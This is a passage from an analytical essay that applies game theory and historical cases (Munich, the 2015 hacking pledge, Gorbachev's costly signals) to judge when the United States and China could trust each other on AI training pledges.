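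(0.6 × 0.2) / (0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.6) = 0.12 / 0.36 ≈ 0.33.

If the analyst instead thinks American departments often follow their own timetables, the probability for an assurance type might be 0.5. Trust would then fall only to 0.30/0.54, or about 0.56. So the rule would destroy a low-stakes pledge with a trust threshold of 0.5 in the first case but not in the second.

Each reading has some support. Bessent had voiced differences with Lutnick over chip restrictions shortly before, after a scandal at Nvidia, which suggests that the departments were not acting together. But he then played down the differences, said everyone was following Trump's instructions, and defended the rule. Trump could have delayed the rule by a week but evidently did not think a delay was worth the effort.

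### Is American safety talk a way to slow China?

Chinese suspicion has a real basis, because a limit on the largest training runs would preserve an American lead of several months if both sides kept it. Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat, thinks Beijing may see proposals for a joint pause as a covert way to contain its rise. In *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, Kimmel mentions a recent Chinese state media article that accused Washington of mixing up AI safety with a geopolitical blockade. Cai's condition for cooperation reflects the same worry. China would exchange incident reports and testing methods, but would not let the United States bring it under rules that Washington alone had written.

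Someone in Beijing who read three American statements from around the 2026 summits together could easily conclude that the United States was using AI safety as a weapon. Ahead of one summit, McGuire, in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, called for a narrow safety dialogue and maximum pressure through export controls, arguing that Beijing would not negotiate in good faith. During the May summit, Anthropic, which has warned more than most companies about dangerous AI, published a paper calling for measures to slow China's progress. Around the same time, Reuters reported an interview in which Bessent said the United States would put American "best practices" and "values" into AI models and then spread them around the world.

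The Trump administration's record is evidence against the claim that safety rules are a trap to hold China back. The administration began by dismissing AI safety altogether, according to ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, while it continued to restrict chips. In Shenzhen, Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI and Xi asked for safety coordination, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). A government that wanted to use safety rules to hold China back would have pressed for them. Trump's position is hardly reassuring, though, because it also suggests that he sees little value in mutual restraint.

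An attempt to control dangerous models can look like economic warfare. In June 2026, for example, Washington demanded that Anthropic cut off all foreign nationals from two of its strongest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing national security. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it took both models offline everywhere. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Governance walls shouldn't hold back the future of AI*, saw this as a return to Cold War tactics. But Anthropic already refused to serve Chinese companies, so the demand changed less for those companies than for Americans and their allies.

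The two governments also test each other's sincerity in different ways. At the Geneva talks in 2024, the American side brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese side brought foreign policy experts who wanted Washington to lift export controls, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). The Fudan researchers call chips the most easily verified test of whether each side means what it says about AI. The Carnegie researchers argue that Washington should refuse to trade chips for safety commitments. If Washington took this advice, it would fail the Chinese test even if it sincerely wanted a pledge. Americans, in turn, would think China did not care about safety if it talked mainly about chips.

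Not everyone in China is suspicious of Western warnings about AI. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (2026) reports that Chinese technology media have received them warmly. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a long essay on the risks of powerful AI in January, a popular Chinese account summarised it faithfully the next day, without treating it as a trick.

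### Signs that Americans would accept limits

The bilateral commitments require too little of Washington to show much about what it would gain from defecting, so debates within the United States are better evidence. Three major proposals to regulate the most advanced AI were before members of Congress in early December 2026, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. One of them, a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act, would also put government evaluators inside AI companies and allow limits on how fast capabilities grow. All three would bind American developers, so they are hard to explain as a plan against China. But none is law, and only the draft had Republican support, from a single backer.

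The American public seems to want both AI safety and a lead over other countries. In a 2025 survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank founded by Eric Schmidt, about four in five American adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety even if development slowed. About as many thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. Both groups could support a pledge that bound China equally. The survey doesn't show what they would want if they suspected China was cheating.

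Fears within the laboratories are more striking, because the people who work there know the technology and would lose money by slowing down. Axios reported on 24 November that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models, and that some wanted training to stop. In September, according to Reuters, OpenAI shelved a model that fell short of its standards in alignment tests. If officials in Washington came to share these fears, they would see more danger in racing, and the payoff from defecting (T) would fall relative to the payoff from mutual cooperation (R).

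Beijing could draw the opposite conclusion from the same reports. Axios also wrote that both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and that staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. From abroad, a laboratory holding back a dangerous model looks much like one hiding its best model to build a secret lead. A Chinese analyst might therefore take American caution as evidence of deception. Outside tests before release would not resolve that suspicion if the companies never released the model.

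### A government with many voices

During and just after the May summit, Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said chip controls had not been a major topic. Trump first said the controls hadn't come up, then said they had and that "something could happen". Secretary of State Marco Rubio acknowledged that Trump had allowed some sales but said it would be "dumb" to sell the most advanced technology to a country that could copy it and get ahead. The Fudan researchers thought these statements reflected a real conflict between wanting to sell chips and wanting to stay ahead.

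Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua says in China Focus' *The Sun Never Sets on U.S.-China Rivalry w/ Sun Chenghao* that many Chinese specialists already thought written strategies were useful under Trump but did not fully capture how Washington made its foreign policy. Beijing therefore has reason to give less weight to both the Action Plan's talk of dominance and the administration's friendlier promises.

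The American bureaucracy adds to the confusion. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* lists nine US offices and agencies involved in advanced AI policy, and finds that none clearly controls model testing, release decisions or risk-reduction talks with China. A June 2026 executive order began setting up classified tests of models' hacking abilities, but developers take part voluntarily.

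Division on the American side lowers Beijing's estimate of p, the probability that America cooperates, even if nobody in Washington is especially untrustworthy. Suppose a training pledge would hold only if the president, the Commerce Department, the Pentagon and the leading companies all honoured it. If Beijing thought each had a 90 per cent chance of complying, and that their decisions were independent, it would estimate the chance of all four complying at 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. That is enough for a pledge with a threshold of 0.5 but not for one with a threshold of 0.8. Trump's term also ends in January 2029, and his successor could withdraw from the pledge.

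Observers of a divided government can also find evidence for whatever they already believe. An analyst who thinks Washington wants to dominate can quote Hegseth and Rubio, while one who wants an agreement can quote the bills in Congress and the frightened engineers, and might then trust a president who shares none of their worries. Both would do better to ask who could keep or break the pledge. For the example cap on training runs, that is mainly the president, the Pentagon and a handful of companies, so a speech by Hegseth matters more than a senator's bill that has not passed.

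### What outsiders know about Washington's payoffs

For a pledge to limit and test large training runs, the public evidence supports the following:

| What affects Washington's payoffs | How well outsiders know it | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Value of staying ahead of China | Known to be high | The Action Plan, officials of both parties |
| Value of slowing China's most advanced AI | Known to be high | Chip controls since 2022 |
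| Value of holding back China's wider economy | Inferred to be lower; officials differ | H200 approvals, conflicting statements |
| Chance that a secret run would bring a decisive lead | Inferred to be higher than China's | Computing power, unreleased models |
| Cost of holding back alone | Inferred to be low for a short time, then rising | The current American lead |
| Fear of losing control of AI | Known among laboratory staff; unknown for the president | Press reports, shelved models |
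| Value of mutual restraint | Unknown | No agreement that has tested it |

Chinese authors are right that Washington wants to lead and to slow Chinese AI at the frontier. But they go beyond the evidence when they attribute three administrations' policies to a single long-term plan, or treat American safety concerns as a cover for containment. These mistakes would lead Beijing to overestimate how much Washington values Chinese weakness for its own sake, and therefore how much Washington would gain from defecting while China cooperates (T).

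But T could be high simply because the United States has far more computing power than China, which makes a secret American training run much more likely to produce a decisive lead than a secret Chinese one. Beijing therefore has a better technical basis for fearing American cheating than Washington has for fearing a sudden Chinese leap. Whether Washington would cheat depends on how much Trump and his successors value mutual restraint. The most direct public evidence so far is Trump's opposition to global rules.

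## When is suspicion the right judgement?

Suspicion can be the best policy even towards a rival that would probably keep its word. A government has to weigh how much it would lose from each possible mistake, as well as how likely the mistake is. Suppose Washington is an assurance type and is considering the pledge from the earlier example, with R = 2, T = 1, P = 0 and S = −1. The table shows what Washington would lose by misjudging Beijing.

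| What Washington believes | Beijing is really an assurance type | Beijing is really an exploiter type |
|---|---|---|
| **Assurance type, so Washington cooperates** | Nothing | P − S = 1 |
| **Exploiter type, so Washington defects** | R − T = 1 if Beijing cooperates anyway; R − P = 2 once Beijing grows suspicious too | Nothing |

If Beijing would cooperate anyway, the two mistakes cause equal losses, so the trust threshold is 0.5. The loss of 2 occurs when Beijing discovers that Washington has cheated and stops cooperating too.

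Suspicion is easier to justify when the loss from cooperating alone is larger. If S falls to −4, Washington loses 4 by trusting an exploiter type. Suppose that, on the evidence, there is a 70 per cent chance that Beijing is sincere, meaning that it will keep the pledge if Washington does. Washington's average loss would then be 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 from trust and 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 from suspicion. It does better by breaking the pledge, although it will probably be cheating an honest partner.

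That changes if Beijing would see the breach and answer it. Suspicion would then cost 0.7 × 2 = 1.4, and Washington would do better to keep the pledge. The lowest chance of sincerity that justifies trust therefore depends on how Beijing would react:

| Loss from trusting an exploiter type (P − S) | If a sincere Beijing would cooperate anyway | If a sincere Beijing would answer defection with defection |
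|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.83 |

A government in the bottom row needs to be very confident in its rival under either assumption, so it won't and shouldn't change its decision when told that the rival is probably honest.

These figures cover a single round. If Washington could discover cheating within a year and leave the pledge, it would lose 1 or 4 once, whereas it would lose 2 in every year of mutual suspicion. After three years, it would have lost more by wrongly suspecting Beijing than it would from the worse case of cheating. But this comparison assumes that Washington could recover from the cheating, and people who fear a secret race to superintelligence think it could not.

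Arguments for suspicion often leave out the rival's reaction. *War and Misperception* (Jervis, 1988) gives an example from Richard Perle, then an aide to Senator Henry Jackson and later an assistant secretary of defense. Perle reasoned that if the Soviet Union was aggressive, the United States would need more arms, and if it was not, buying them would only waste some money. This assumes that the build-up would not have alarmed a peaceful Soviet government. If it had frightened that government into arming too, the result would have been worse for the United States than the wasted money.

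How much a state can lose also depends on its position. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain could wait for an aggressor to show itself, because an island with a stable government could still respond in time. Austria could not wait, because it was surrounded by strong powers and feared that foreign revolutions would spread. Jervis used this contrast to explain why states that can withstand being cheated find it easier to trust. With its lead in computing power, the United States is closer to Britain's position for now, at least on a pledge that it could leave quickly. But Jervis also noted that a state that is safe because it is stronger than everyone else has less to lose if cooperation collapses, so its rivals have less leverage over it. The US lead therefore also gives Beijing a reason not to take a risk on Washington.

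### Frightened rivals and aggressive ones

The table assumes that Washington knows how Beijing would respond to firmness. Two models of conflict that Jervis set out in the 1970s give opposite answers. In the spiral model, a government threatens or punishes a rival, believing this will improve its behaviour. The rival is frightened or angry and becomes more hostile. The first government decides that it was too mild and adds more punishment, until a small disagreement becomes a large one. In the deterrence model, a government makes concessions in the same belief. The rival concludes that threats work and demands more. When the first government finally stands firm, the rival doesn't believe it and goes too far.

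MIT OpenCourseWare's *The "Spiral Model" vs. The "Deterrence Model"* (2017), a handout from a course on American foreign policy, lists conditions that favour concessions or firmness. Concessions are more dangerous when the rival is an aggressor and knows it, because it will assume that the other side knows too and is giving way out of weakness. They are also more dangerous when the rival is strong, its demands are illegitimate, or the concession would make it stronger. Giving China access to advanced chips would strengthen it in this way, but promising to report accidents would not. The handout makes an exception for aggressors that do not see themselves as aggressors. Such a state may take firmness as an unprovoked attack, so concessions may be safer.

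The conditions are hard to apply because most of them depend on what the rival wants, which is the point in dispute. A crisis rarely settles that dispute. In the autumn of 1950, American troops advanced through North Korea towards the Yalu River on the Chinese border. Secretary of State Dean Acheson saw no danger that China would intervene to defend itself, because he thought the Chinese understood that the United States was no threat to them. When China did intervene, American leaders were still sure that it had no reason for alarm, so they attributed the attack to unremitting hostility. The intervention fitted the spiral model if China had been afraid and the deterrence model if it had not.

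Rising tension does not prove that the spiral model is right either. In the 1930s, before the crisis that Stein treated as deadlock, the United States and Japan answered each other's moves with steadily harsher ones. Jervis thought this sequence mostly revealed a conflict that already existed. Historians have argued similarly about the Seven Years' War (1756–1763). Patrice Higonnet thought Britain and France had escalated a trivial quarrel into a war that neither wanted. Geoffrey Blainey replied that they had been fighting over control of North America from the start, and had begun with small moves only because each expected the other to give in.

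A rival's inaction is also ambiguous. If Beijing did nothing after a new American chip restriction, one analyst could say that firmness had worked and another that Beijing had never planned to act. Easing the pressure would be more informative, because a frightened rival should relax and an aggressive one should ask for more. But if the rival is aggressive, the concession will have helped it.

The political science website Good Authority notes that the scholarly literature gives little guidance on when each dynamic will prevail. Jervis advised choosing policies that would not fail disastrously if the judgement behind them was wrong. A government should be firm without cornering a frightened rival, and conciliatory without tempting an aggressive one. He admitted that neither officials nor academics had worked out how to do this. For AI, a limit on training that included inspections and let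 either side leave at short notice would come closer to following his advice than an unconditional pause or an all-out race.

### Britain and Hitler

Britain's policy towards Nazi Germany is the best-known case of a government underestimating a rival's hostility. The mistake was understandable, because many British leaders believed that fear of encirclement had helped to cause the First World War and thought the same fear was driving German hostility in the 1930s. If they had been right, threats would have made Germany more hostile.

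In June 1935 Britain and Germany agreed that the German navy would stay within 35 per cent of the tonnage of the British fleet. Germany had so few ships that it could not have reached the limit for years, so keeping to it revealed very little about German intentions. At Munich in September 1938, Britain and France accepted Germany's annexation of the Sudetenland, the largely German-speaking borderland of Czechoslovakia, which Hitler called his last territorial demand in Europe. The territory contained most of the Czech border fortifications. In March 1939 German troops occupied Prague and took over the Czech army's weapons and some of Europe's largest arms factories. Hitler renounced the naval agreement the following month. Each concession had left Britain facing a stronger opponent, the danger the handout describes.

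Jervis argues that a correct reading of Hitler would have led the British and French to go to war much sooner, while they were still the stronger side and had a chance of a quick victory. Defenders of Neville Chamberlain, the prime minister at Munich, reply that the delay gave Britain time to build fighters and radar stations. Jervis thought war would have come either way. Both sides preferred fighting to making the concessions peace required. This was close to a deadlock, so, as Stein's result implies, accurate beliefs would not have produced a lasting agreement. The British error affected when the war began and how destructive it was.

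Hitler also misjudged Britain. In the summer of 1939 he doubted that it would fight, and in the spring of 1940 he expected it to make peace. These mistakes seem to fit the deterrence model, in which an aggressor fails to believe a late show of firmness. But Jervis suspected that a better-informed Hitler would have been more dangerous, because he could have found a way to fight on better terms. The opponents of appeasement were partly wrong too, since they thought firmness could stop Hitler without a war.

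The officials who suspected Hitler turned out to be right, but that does not prove they had reasoned better. Robert Vansittart, the senior official at the Foreign Office, correctly concluded soon after Hitler took power that Germany would rearm as fast as it could and overturn the existing order, though some military officials disagreed. Vansittart said he "knew the Germans better", but Jervis could not see that Vansittart had more evidence or a better argument than the people he criticised. An official who distrusted every German leader on principle would have been right about Hitler but wrong about Bismarck after 1871.

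### The argument that nobody can know

Some scholars think a government should not try to sort its rivals into types. Offensive realism, a theory most closely associated with the political scientist John Mearsheimer, holds that great powers can never be sure of one another's intentions, so they seek as much power as they can get. *Why the United States and China Are on a Collision Course*, a 2015 Belfer Center policy brief by Sebastian Rosato of the University of Notre Dame, applies the argument about intentions to the two countries.

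Rosato's first argument is that only a handful of people in each capital know the state's plans for using force, and they can lie about them. A state that plans an attack may act peacefully, while a peaceful one may act tough to discourage attackers. Outsiders also cannot infer a state's plans from the kind of state it is. A state that only wants to be safe might try to destroy its rivals to become safer, and Rosato thinks democracies are no more peaceful than other states. Behaviour is a poor guide as well, because great powers seldom disarm enough to prove they are peaceful and often break the rules of the institutions they join.

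His last argument, that a long pledge depends on how future leaders behave, is the hardest to answer. Even if Washington knew Xi's intentions today, it couldn't be certain about his successor's, or about Xi's own after a breakthrough in Chinese chipmaking. Suppose Washington is 90 per cent sure that Beijing is an assurance type, and thinks an assurance type has a 10 per cent chance each year of turning into an exploiter type. If it learned nothing more, its trust would fall to 0.53 after five years and 0.48 after six. It could keep the pledge that requires less trust for five years, but its trust would drop below the 0.8 needed for the other pledge in the second year.

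This is a good argument for short commitments and regular checks, but a much weaker one for assuming the worst. Rosato shows that the probability of Beijing's cooperation is less than 1, but a government can keep the pledge that risks little even if that probability is only 0.6. To reject every pledge that exposes it to any loss, a government would have to treat the probability as 0, which uncertainty does not justify. Intentions can also change for the better. Jervis, in *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War*, credits the rapid progress in arms control under Mikhail Gorbachev mainly to changes inside the Soviet Union. A government that expected the worst of every Soviet leader would have had trouble taking advantage of those changes.

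*Dueling Realisms* (Brooks, 1997) argues that neorealists, the school that includes Mearsheimer, base their case mainly on the mere possibility of an attack. They point out that war can destroy a state, that nobody can be certain of another's intentions, and that a state can rely only on its own defences. Brooks accepts that these facts could make a state cautious but denies that they compel a rational one to plan only for the worst case. Defence costs money that a state could spend on its economy, and its future military strength depends on that economy. A state facing a small enough risk of attack may therefore do better by accepting some of it. The United States has accepted such a risk for decades from Britain and France, whose submarines could destroy American cities.

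Brooks mentions three states that put their economies ahead of the fullest possible protection: Britain in the mid-1930s, the Soviet Union in the late 1980s and Ukraine in the 1990s. These cases show that real governments weigh probabilities. They are less reassuring as models to follow, since Britain was soon at war with Germany and Russia began seizing Ukrainian territory in 2014. Neither disaster proves that the original estimate was unreasonable, because unlikely things sometimes happen, but both are examples of a large P − S.

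Scholars now have a version of this dispute about China. *What Does China Want?* (Kang, Wong and Chan, 2025) examined 12,000 Chinese articles and hundreds of speeches by Xi, and concluded that China is a status quo power with limited, long-standing aims, mainly concerning borders, sovereignty and foreign trade. *The Challenges of Asking "What China Wants"* (Gruffydd-Jones, 2026) objected that such data show only what China says it wants. *What Does China Want?* had anticipated this objection, arguing that Beijing at least wants its own people to believe these things, but a government may not believe what it tells its people.

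*The Challenge of Studying What China Wants* (Doshi, Ghiselli and colleagues, 2026) includes Gruffydd-Jones's objection and three others. Andrea Ghiselli and Todd Hall argued in their letter that counting mentions of the United States misses the euphemisms Beijing normally uses to attack it, such as "some people" and "certain countries" in People's Daily. Another letter argued that even if China's goals had not changed, China had taken more risks as it grew stronger. A stronger China might likewise gain more by cheating on an AI pledge, and so become an exploiter type even if its goals stayed the same.

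Studying intentions is still useful. Scobell and He (2026) find that Americans who disagree about how strong China is are all obsessed with its capabilities and give too little thought to how Beijing intends to use them. In *Half right, all wrong*, a summary of their article, they warn that ignoring intentions encourages both sides to assume the worst. Speeches and articles can't reveal a rival's payoffs for certain, but they can move an estimate from 0.4 to 0.6, which would be enough to change the decision about a low-stakes pledge.

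### The 2015 pledge on commercial hacking

On 25 September 2015, Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping made the hacking promise that Americans often cite against Beijing. They said their governments would not hack to steal intellectual property for commercial advantage, or "knowingly support" anyone who did. They also agreed to help each other investigate cybercrime and to set up a hotline and two high-level working groups, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. The promise did not cover spying for military or political purposes, and it did not provide for inspections.

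The best public measurement of what followed is in FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016). FireEye, an American cybersecurity company, traced 72 groups that it believed were based in China or worked for Chinese interests. It counted 262 successful break-ins between early 2013 and mid-2016, 182 of them on American organisations' networks. The Christian Science Monitor reported that active break-ins fell from 60 in February 2013 to a handful in the spring of 2016, but it also quoted a critic who thought the sample was too small to show a trend. FireEye could see mostly its own customers' networks. It also sold protection against such attacks, so it had little reason to exaggerate a decline.

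But the decline began in the middle of 2014, more than a year before the pledge. FireEye saw a further drop just before Xi's visit to Washington, and thought Beijing might have arranged it to avoid embarrassment at the summit. The hacking also continued afterwards. Thirteen groups broke into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan between September 2015 and June 2016. In one case, hackers who had broken into an American technology company were gathering data on navigation software, apparently to steal it. In several others, FireEye saw no theft, only preparations that would have made it possible.

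There are several explanations for the fall, and more than one may be true:

- Xi was bringing military hacking under central control and punishing officers who used state resources for private gain. Lawfare, an American website on law and national security, read FireEye's evidence as giving this the largest role.
- American pressure was rising. The Justice Department indicted five Chinese military officers in May 2014, just before the decline began, and the Obama administration was preparing sanctions in the weeks before the summit. Some of its officials thought the mixture of threats and diplomacy had worked, according to MIT Technology Review.
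- The hackers may have become harder to detect, or moved to other targets. The Council on Foreign Relations cited a finding by Kaspersky, a Russian security company, that Chinese hacking of Russia's defence, nuclear and aviation industries nearly tripled in the first seven months of 2016.

American officials were unsure whether China was complying. In June 2016 a senior official told reporters that the government was "still doing an assessment", Fortune (2016) reported. The Chinese Foreign Ministry said that China opposed commercial hacking and cracked down on it, according to Carrier Management (2016).

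In December 2018 the US Justice Department charged two Chinese men with stealing secrets from technology companies and dozens of other organisations, and said that they had worked with China's Ministry of State Security. Deputy Attorney General Rod Rosenstein said the hacking violated the commitment China had made. Beijing denied the charges. The United States had started a trade war that summer, and an assurance type might have responded by deciding that cooperation was over. But prosecutors dated part of the campaign to about 2014. If they were right, the hacking began before the tariffs and continued after the pledge, so it cannot have been a response to the trade war.

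Even the years when hacking fell are weaker evidence of Beijing's preferences than they seem, because an exploiter type will also behave well under a credible threat. Suppose Washington initially saw a 0.6 probability that Beijing was an assurance type on this issue, and thought an assurance type would cut its hacking with probability 0.9. If an exploiter type facing sanctions would do the same with probability 0.7, seeing hacking fall would raise Washington's 0.6 only to 0.66. If an exploiter type would cut back with probability 0.2 without the threat, the same fall in its absence would raise the 0.6 to 0.87.

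The later charges are stronger evidence, but they concern an unusual bargain. The United States said it had no policy of stealing secrets for its companies, so the pledge required it to give up very little. Beijing was supposed to give up something valuable, mainly in return for a smoother summit and no sanctions. A cap on training runs would also restrain American laboratories, and that restraint might be worth far more to Beijing, so a government that cheated on the earlier pledge could still prefer to keep to the cap.

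The case is more useful as a guide to wording a pledge. Navigation software can help both an airline and an air force, so an investigator who finds a stolen copy in China may be unable to tell whether the theft broke the promise. The 72 groups probably included soldiers, contractors, patriotic volunteers and criminals, and FireEye doubted that the state directed them all to the same degree. The words "knowingly support" let Beijing disown many of them. A limit on AI that exempted military work, or covered only what a government knowingly allowed, would have the same gaps. American suspicion would be reasonable under those terms even if Beijing had signed in good faith.

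### What open archives would not settle

Access to a rival's private messages would not necessarily settle arguments about whether suspicion is justified. The historian Robert Seton-Watson thought that Benjamin Disraeli's government greatly exaggerated Russian ambitions during the Eastern crisis of the 1870s, and that the tsar's telegrams to his ambassador in London would have reassured even its most anti-Russian member. But Jervis pointed out that if the tsar had known the British could read his telegrams, he could have used them to deceive, and the British would have had no reason to believe them.

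Jervis thought intentions might remain impossible to determine even for historians who have every relevant record and no longer need to fear being deceived. Leaders write some documents to persuade colleagues, and may work out what they wanted only after they have acted. The records may also not show whether a rival's judgement was sound, because an official who put the chance of an attack at 90% was not necessarily wrong if none came.

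Before the First World War, Eyre Crowe of the British Foreign Office argued in a memorandum that Germany's conduct suggested it was seeking dominance. Sanderson, a retired official, wrote a rebuttal. Seventy years later, Jervis wrote that nobody could yet be sure which of them had been right, even though the German government had collapsed in 1918 and scholars had since read many of its papers.

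## How can a state show what it really prefers?

A state that would keep an AI pledge cannot prove it by saying so, because a state that planned to cheat would say the same. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, talk alone did lower the risk of an arms race, but some exploiter types still posed as doves. To be believed, a government usually has to send what political scientists call a costly signal, an act whose burdens an assurance type would accept but an exploiter type would not.

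To show what it really prefers, a state has to make a sacrifice that would be greater for an exploiter than for a sincere state. If Washington scrapped a billion dollars' worth of its own chips, it would lose the same chips whether or not it was sincere. Beijing would learn that Washington badly wanted its trust, but an exploiter might want that trust even more.

### Kydd's two-round model

Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, worked out when two distrustful states can reassure each other with costly signals. Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, set out the model with simple payoffs:

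| | R | T | P | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Assurance type** | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| **Exploiter type** | 1 | 2 | 0 | −1 |

Each state knows its own type but knows only the probability that the other is an assurance type. Both choose at the same time, see what the other did, revise their trust, and then choose again. The payoffs in the table apply to the second round, and are multiplied by α in the first, where α is the size of the first round's stakes relative to the second's.

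Suppose each state gives the other a 0.3 chance of being an assurance type. The trust threshold for these payoffs is 0.5, so neither would cooperate if they met only once. With two rounds, assurance types could cooperate in the first while exploiter types defect. An assurance type would then cooperate again in the second round only if the other state had also cooperated in the first.

The plan holds only if neither type would do better by departing from it. These are the expected payoffs over both rounds from each opening move, if the other state follows the plan:

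| First-round stakes (α) | Assurance type cooperates | Assurance type defects | Exploiter type cooperates | Exploiter type defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.58 | 0.06 | 0.52 | 0.12 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.60 | −0.20 | 1.20 |

When α is 0.2, an exploiter type does better by posing as an assurance type. It gives up little in the first round and then cheats a trusting partner when more is at stake. If every exploiter did this, nobody would trust a cooperative move, so in equilibrium exploiters pose only some of the time. When α is 2, even an assurance type defects, because it would lose too much to a rival that is probably an exploiter. When α is 1, both types do best by following the plan, and a single cooperative move identifies an assurance type.

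With these payoffs and any trust t below 0.5, the plan works if

2t ≤ α ≤ 2t / (1 − 2t).

When the stakes are below the lower limit, exploiter types cooperate to pass as assurance types, and when they are above the upper limit, assurance types are too afraid to cooperate. The upper limit always exceeds the lower one, so there is always an intermediate stake at which only assurance types cooperate. Kydd made this claim in a 2005 book, quoted by Yoder and Haynes, writing that security seekers can cooperate "no matter how mistrustful they are to begin with". The claim holds because both types lose the same amount by cooperating alone, but only an exploiter type gives something up by not cheating a cooperative partner. The exploiter type is therefore the first to stop cooperating as the stakes rise.

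Low trust makes the range of workable stakes much narrower:

| Initial trust | Lowest stakes that work | Highest stakes that work |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.80 | 4.00 |
| 0.30 | 0.60 | 1.50 |
| 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 0.01 | 0.0200 | 0.0204 |

In the last row, a government would have to judge the value of a concession to within about 2 per cent. Critics such as Rosato call this a Goldilocks problem and doubt that real concessions are often the right size. The right stakes make reassurance possible but not certain, because mutual defection in both rounds is always another equilibrium.

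### Gorbachev's concessions

Kydd applied the model to Mikhail Gorbachev, who became Soviet leader in March 1985, when the American government trusted little that Moscow said. One of Gorbachev's first offers probably gave up too little to be convincing. In August 1985 the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons and invited the United States to do the same. The Reagan administration called this propaganda, because the Soviets had just finished a series of tests and would lose little by pausing. That explanation became weaker as the pause went on for about a year and a half while American tests continued.

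Moscow gave up more under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of December 1987, which abolished American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. Gorbachev had dropped a demand that Washington first accept limits on missile defence. He also gave up the SS-23, although Soviet generals said its range was too short for the treaty to cover.

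Kydd regarded the treaty as the first important costly signal of Soviet intentions. Its stakes were intermediate in the model's sense. A government that hoped to intimidate Western Europe would have wanted to keep the missiles, while a sincere one could risk giving them up because it still had thousands of other nuclear weapons.

Later steps were larger. Soviet troops began leaving Afghanistan in May 1988. That December, Gorbachev told the United Nations that the Soviet Union would cut its armed forces by 500,000 and withdraw six tank divisions from Eastern Europe, whatever the West did. In 1989 he let the Communist governments of Eastern Europe fall without sending in troops. An exploiter type would have been very unlikely to give up the region on which Soviet power in Europe rested.

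Historians and political scientists disagree about whether the concessions created trust or depended on it. Wheeler, Baker and Considine (2016), in *Trust or verification?*, argue that Gorbachev accepted the INF Treaty's strict inspections because he had already come to see the Americans as more trustworthy. They regard accepting inspections as an act of trust because inspections expose a state to its rival. Greiner, in *The INF Treaty in Perspective*, also thinks the treaty depended on Reagan and Gorbachev learning to trust each other after a rough start.

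This is compatible with Kydd's model, in which a rise in trust from 0.1 to 0.3 raises the highest stakes an assurance type will accept from 0.25 to 1.5. The leaders' early meetings could have built enough trust for them to accept a treaty that would have been too risky in 1985.

The Soviet economy was also in trouble, and Moscow may have made the concessions because it could no longer afford the rivalry. If so, they were still useful evidence of what it preferred at the time, but weaker evidence of what a richer Soviet Union would do.

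### Decisions at home

Some of the Soviet changes that impressed American officials concerned human rights rather than weapons. In December 1986 Gorbachev released the physicist and dissident Andrei Sakharov from internal exile. Secretary of State George Shultz later wrote that this affected some of Gorbachev's harshest sceptics. The number of Jews allowed to leave the Soviet Union rose from about 1,000 in 1986 to tens of thousands a year by the end of the decade. Newspapers began to print criticism that had once been dangerous. Jack Matlock, the Soviet specialist on Reagan's National Security Council staff, thought progress on human rights did most to persuade Shultz that the two governments had compatible goals.

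Domestic decisions have an advantage over arms cuts. In Kydd's model, the stakes of a gesture can be too high for an assurance type, which fears that its rival will exploit it. But the United States could do little to exploit the release of a dissident, and Gorbachev could expect much the same benefits from a freer press whatever Washington did. Political scientists who have added domestic decisions to the model find that the stakes have no upper limit if a government's payoff depends little enough on what its rival does, so even a deeply distrusted government can risk a large gesture.

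A domestic decision is informative only if it is connected to what the government wants abroad, and that connection can be weak. The decision doesn't have to be liberal to be informative. After Park Chung-hee seized power in South Korea in 1961, American intelligence analysts could not rule out that he was a Communist agent, because he had once had Communist ties. His government's harsh campaign against Communists helped reassure Washington. *The Domestic Sources of International Reputation* (Goldfien, Joseph and McManus 2022) argues more generally that leaders' choices at home shape their reputations abroad.

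Domestic political risk can also make a concession to a rival more convincing. In *Getting Your Message Across*, a dissertation on Cold War signals, Bowen (2021) finds that policymakers believe reassurance when the leaders offering it risk their own political position. Gorbachev took that risk, and in August 1991 hardliners tried to overthrow him.

### Two laboratory tests

Yoder and Haynes tested Kydd's model on 321 people at Purdue University, almost all of them undergraduates. In each game, a computer paired two players at random and made each an assurance type or an exploiter type. Players knew their own type and the chance (one third, one half or two thirds) that the other was an assurance type. First-round stakes ranged from 0.2 to 2. In the second round, an assurance type earned $1 if both cooperated, $0.67 for defecting alone, $0.33 if both defected and nothing for cooperating alone.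 An exploiter type earned $1 for defecting alone and $0.67 if both cooperated, and the other amounts were the same. Between rounds, the players guessed each other's type, earned $0.50 for a correct guess, and reported how confident they were.

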